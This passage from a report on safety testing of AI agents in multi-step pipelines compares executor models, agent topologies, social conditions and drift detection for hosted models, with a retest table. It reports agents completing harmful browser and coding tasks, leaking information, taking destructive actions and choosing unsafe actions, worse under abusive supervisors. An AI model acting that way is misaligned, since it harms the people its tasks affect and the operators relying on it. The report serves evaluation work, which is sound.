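The new scenarios also weaken the earlier sign that DeepSeek is safer than GPT when each is tested alone but less safe as an executor. On the other 84 scenarios, DeepSeek complied with 26.2% of direct requests and GPT with 12.7%. Adding each model's total effect to its standalone rate gives roughly 20% for DeepSeek and 15% for GPT in the pipeline. DeepSeek was less safe in both settings, so choosing an executor by the standalone results would have correctly favored GPT.

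The safest way to connect agents can also depend on the task. Hagag and colleagues compared a star, where one orchestrator passes work to every other agent, with a chain, where each agent sees only the previous agent's output. GPT-4o completed more harmful browser tasks in a star (31%) than in a chain (16%), but fewer harmful coding tasks (17.5% in a star and 42.5% in a chain).

### When rankings agree across models

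Some findings about dangerous conditions hold across models. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 210 office tasks under 16 sets of social conditions, such as a supportive or abusive supervisor, careful or reckless colleagues, and resentful memories. They ranked the conditions from safest to most dangerous for each model, then compared the rankings between each pair of models. The median rank correlation was 0.87 for leaking information, 0.70 for destructive actions and 0.72 for poor work, where 1 means identical rankings. Changing the supervisor, colleagues or memories from positive to negative made all six models less safe.

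A team can therefore use one model to find conditions worth testing on the next. But the same conditions can be worst for two models and still affect one much more than the other. For example, a test in neutral conditions would have missed nearly all of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Replacing Gemini with Claude changed the unsafe rate from 33.8% to 32.4% in neutral conditions, but raised it from 51.0% to 74.5% with an abusive supervisor and protective colleagues.

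Agreement also weakens when the kind of response changes. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed one fact in a scenario so that a proposed action went from safe to unsafe, then measured how much the change affected six models' judgments of the action and their choices when they could act freely. Across combinations of model and type of fact, the rank correlation between judgments and choices was only 0.47. GLM-4.7-Flash was more sensitive to the change than DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its judgments (58.8 points against 52.8) but less sensitive in its choices (1.7 against 10.8). GLM chose the unsafe action 98.3% of the time. Asking models whether actions are safe is therefore a poor way to choose an executor.

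### When does a result expire?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is dated October 2026 but tested model versions from February. By November, the three leading models in *ShellBench* were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2, and the earlier study had tested none of them. Its results still describe the models it tested, but they may not apply to any model a team can now buy.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can update the weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that users call. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes by regularly requesting a single token from each service and recording the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. A sudden shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the service has changed.

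The researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. At that rate, a pipeline using three separate services would have about a 39% chance of at least one change in a similar period, if changes at different services are independent. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so open weights don't guarantee that a hosted copy stays the same. A shift in token probabilities doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, but monitoring for shifts is a cheap way to tell when a safety check is due.

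*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of tasks, which shows what has changed, and a fresh set with different kinds of requests. It also proposes measuring how often the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. That figure needs to be compared with reruns of the same model, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses to see how much apparent drift is noise.

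A small permanent set of scenarios can detect only large changes. If run-to-run variation is the same as in the invented office data, running the same 40 scenarios five times each before and after an update gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of about six points. A team that ran this check every week at the 5% significance level would also get two or three false alarms a year, so it should do more runs after an alarm before replacing the model.

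### What to rerun and what to keep

A sensible retest depends on what changed:

| Change | What to rerun | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates a model under the same name | The permanent set first, then the full test if results move | Scenarios and saved messages from roles before the updated one |
| A new model fills a role | The swap, interleaved with the current reference configuration | Scenarios and estimates of run-to-run variation, for planning |
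| A prompt or message route changes | Every swap that still matters for a decision | Scenarios |
| The pipeline gains a tool or permission | The old scenarios, plus new ones that use it | The old scenarios' design |
| The pipeline gets a new kind of task | New scenarios in both configurations | Results for the old tasks, if nothing else changed |
| The judge changes | Scoring of the stored runs from both configurations | The runs themselves |

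Prompt changes warrant a full retest because they can affect the two models differently, as the BBQ instructions did with Opus and Mistral. The same applies to any change in the information a role receives. If the office scaffold starts removing senders' addresses before the executor reads the requests, an earlier comparison between executors A and B may no longer hold.

The reference configuration needs new runs even when its model names haven't changed, because an unannounced model update since the last test could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the swap.
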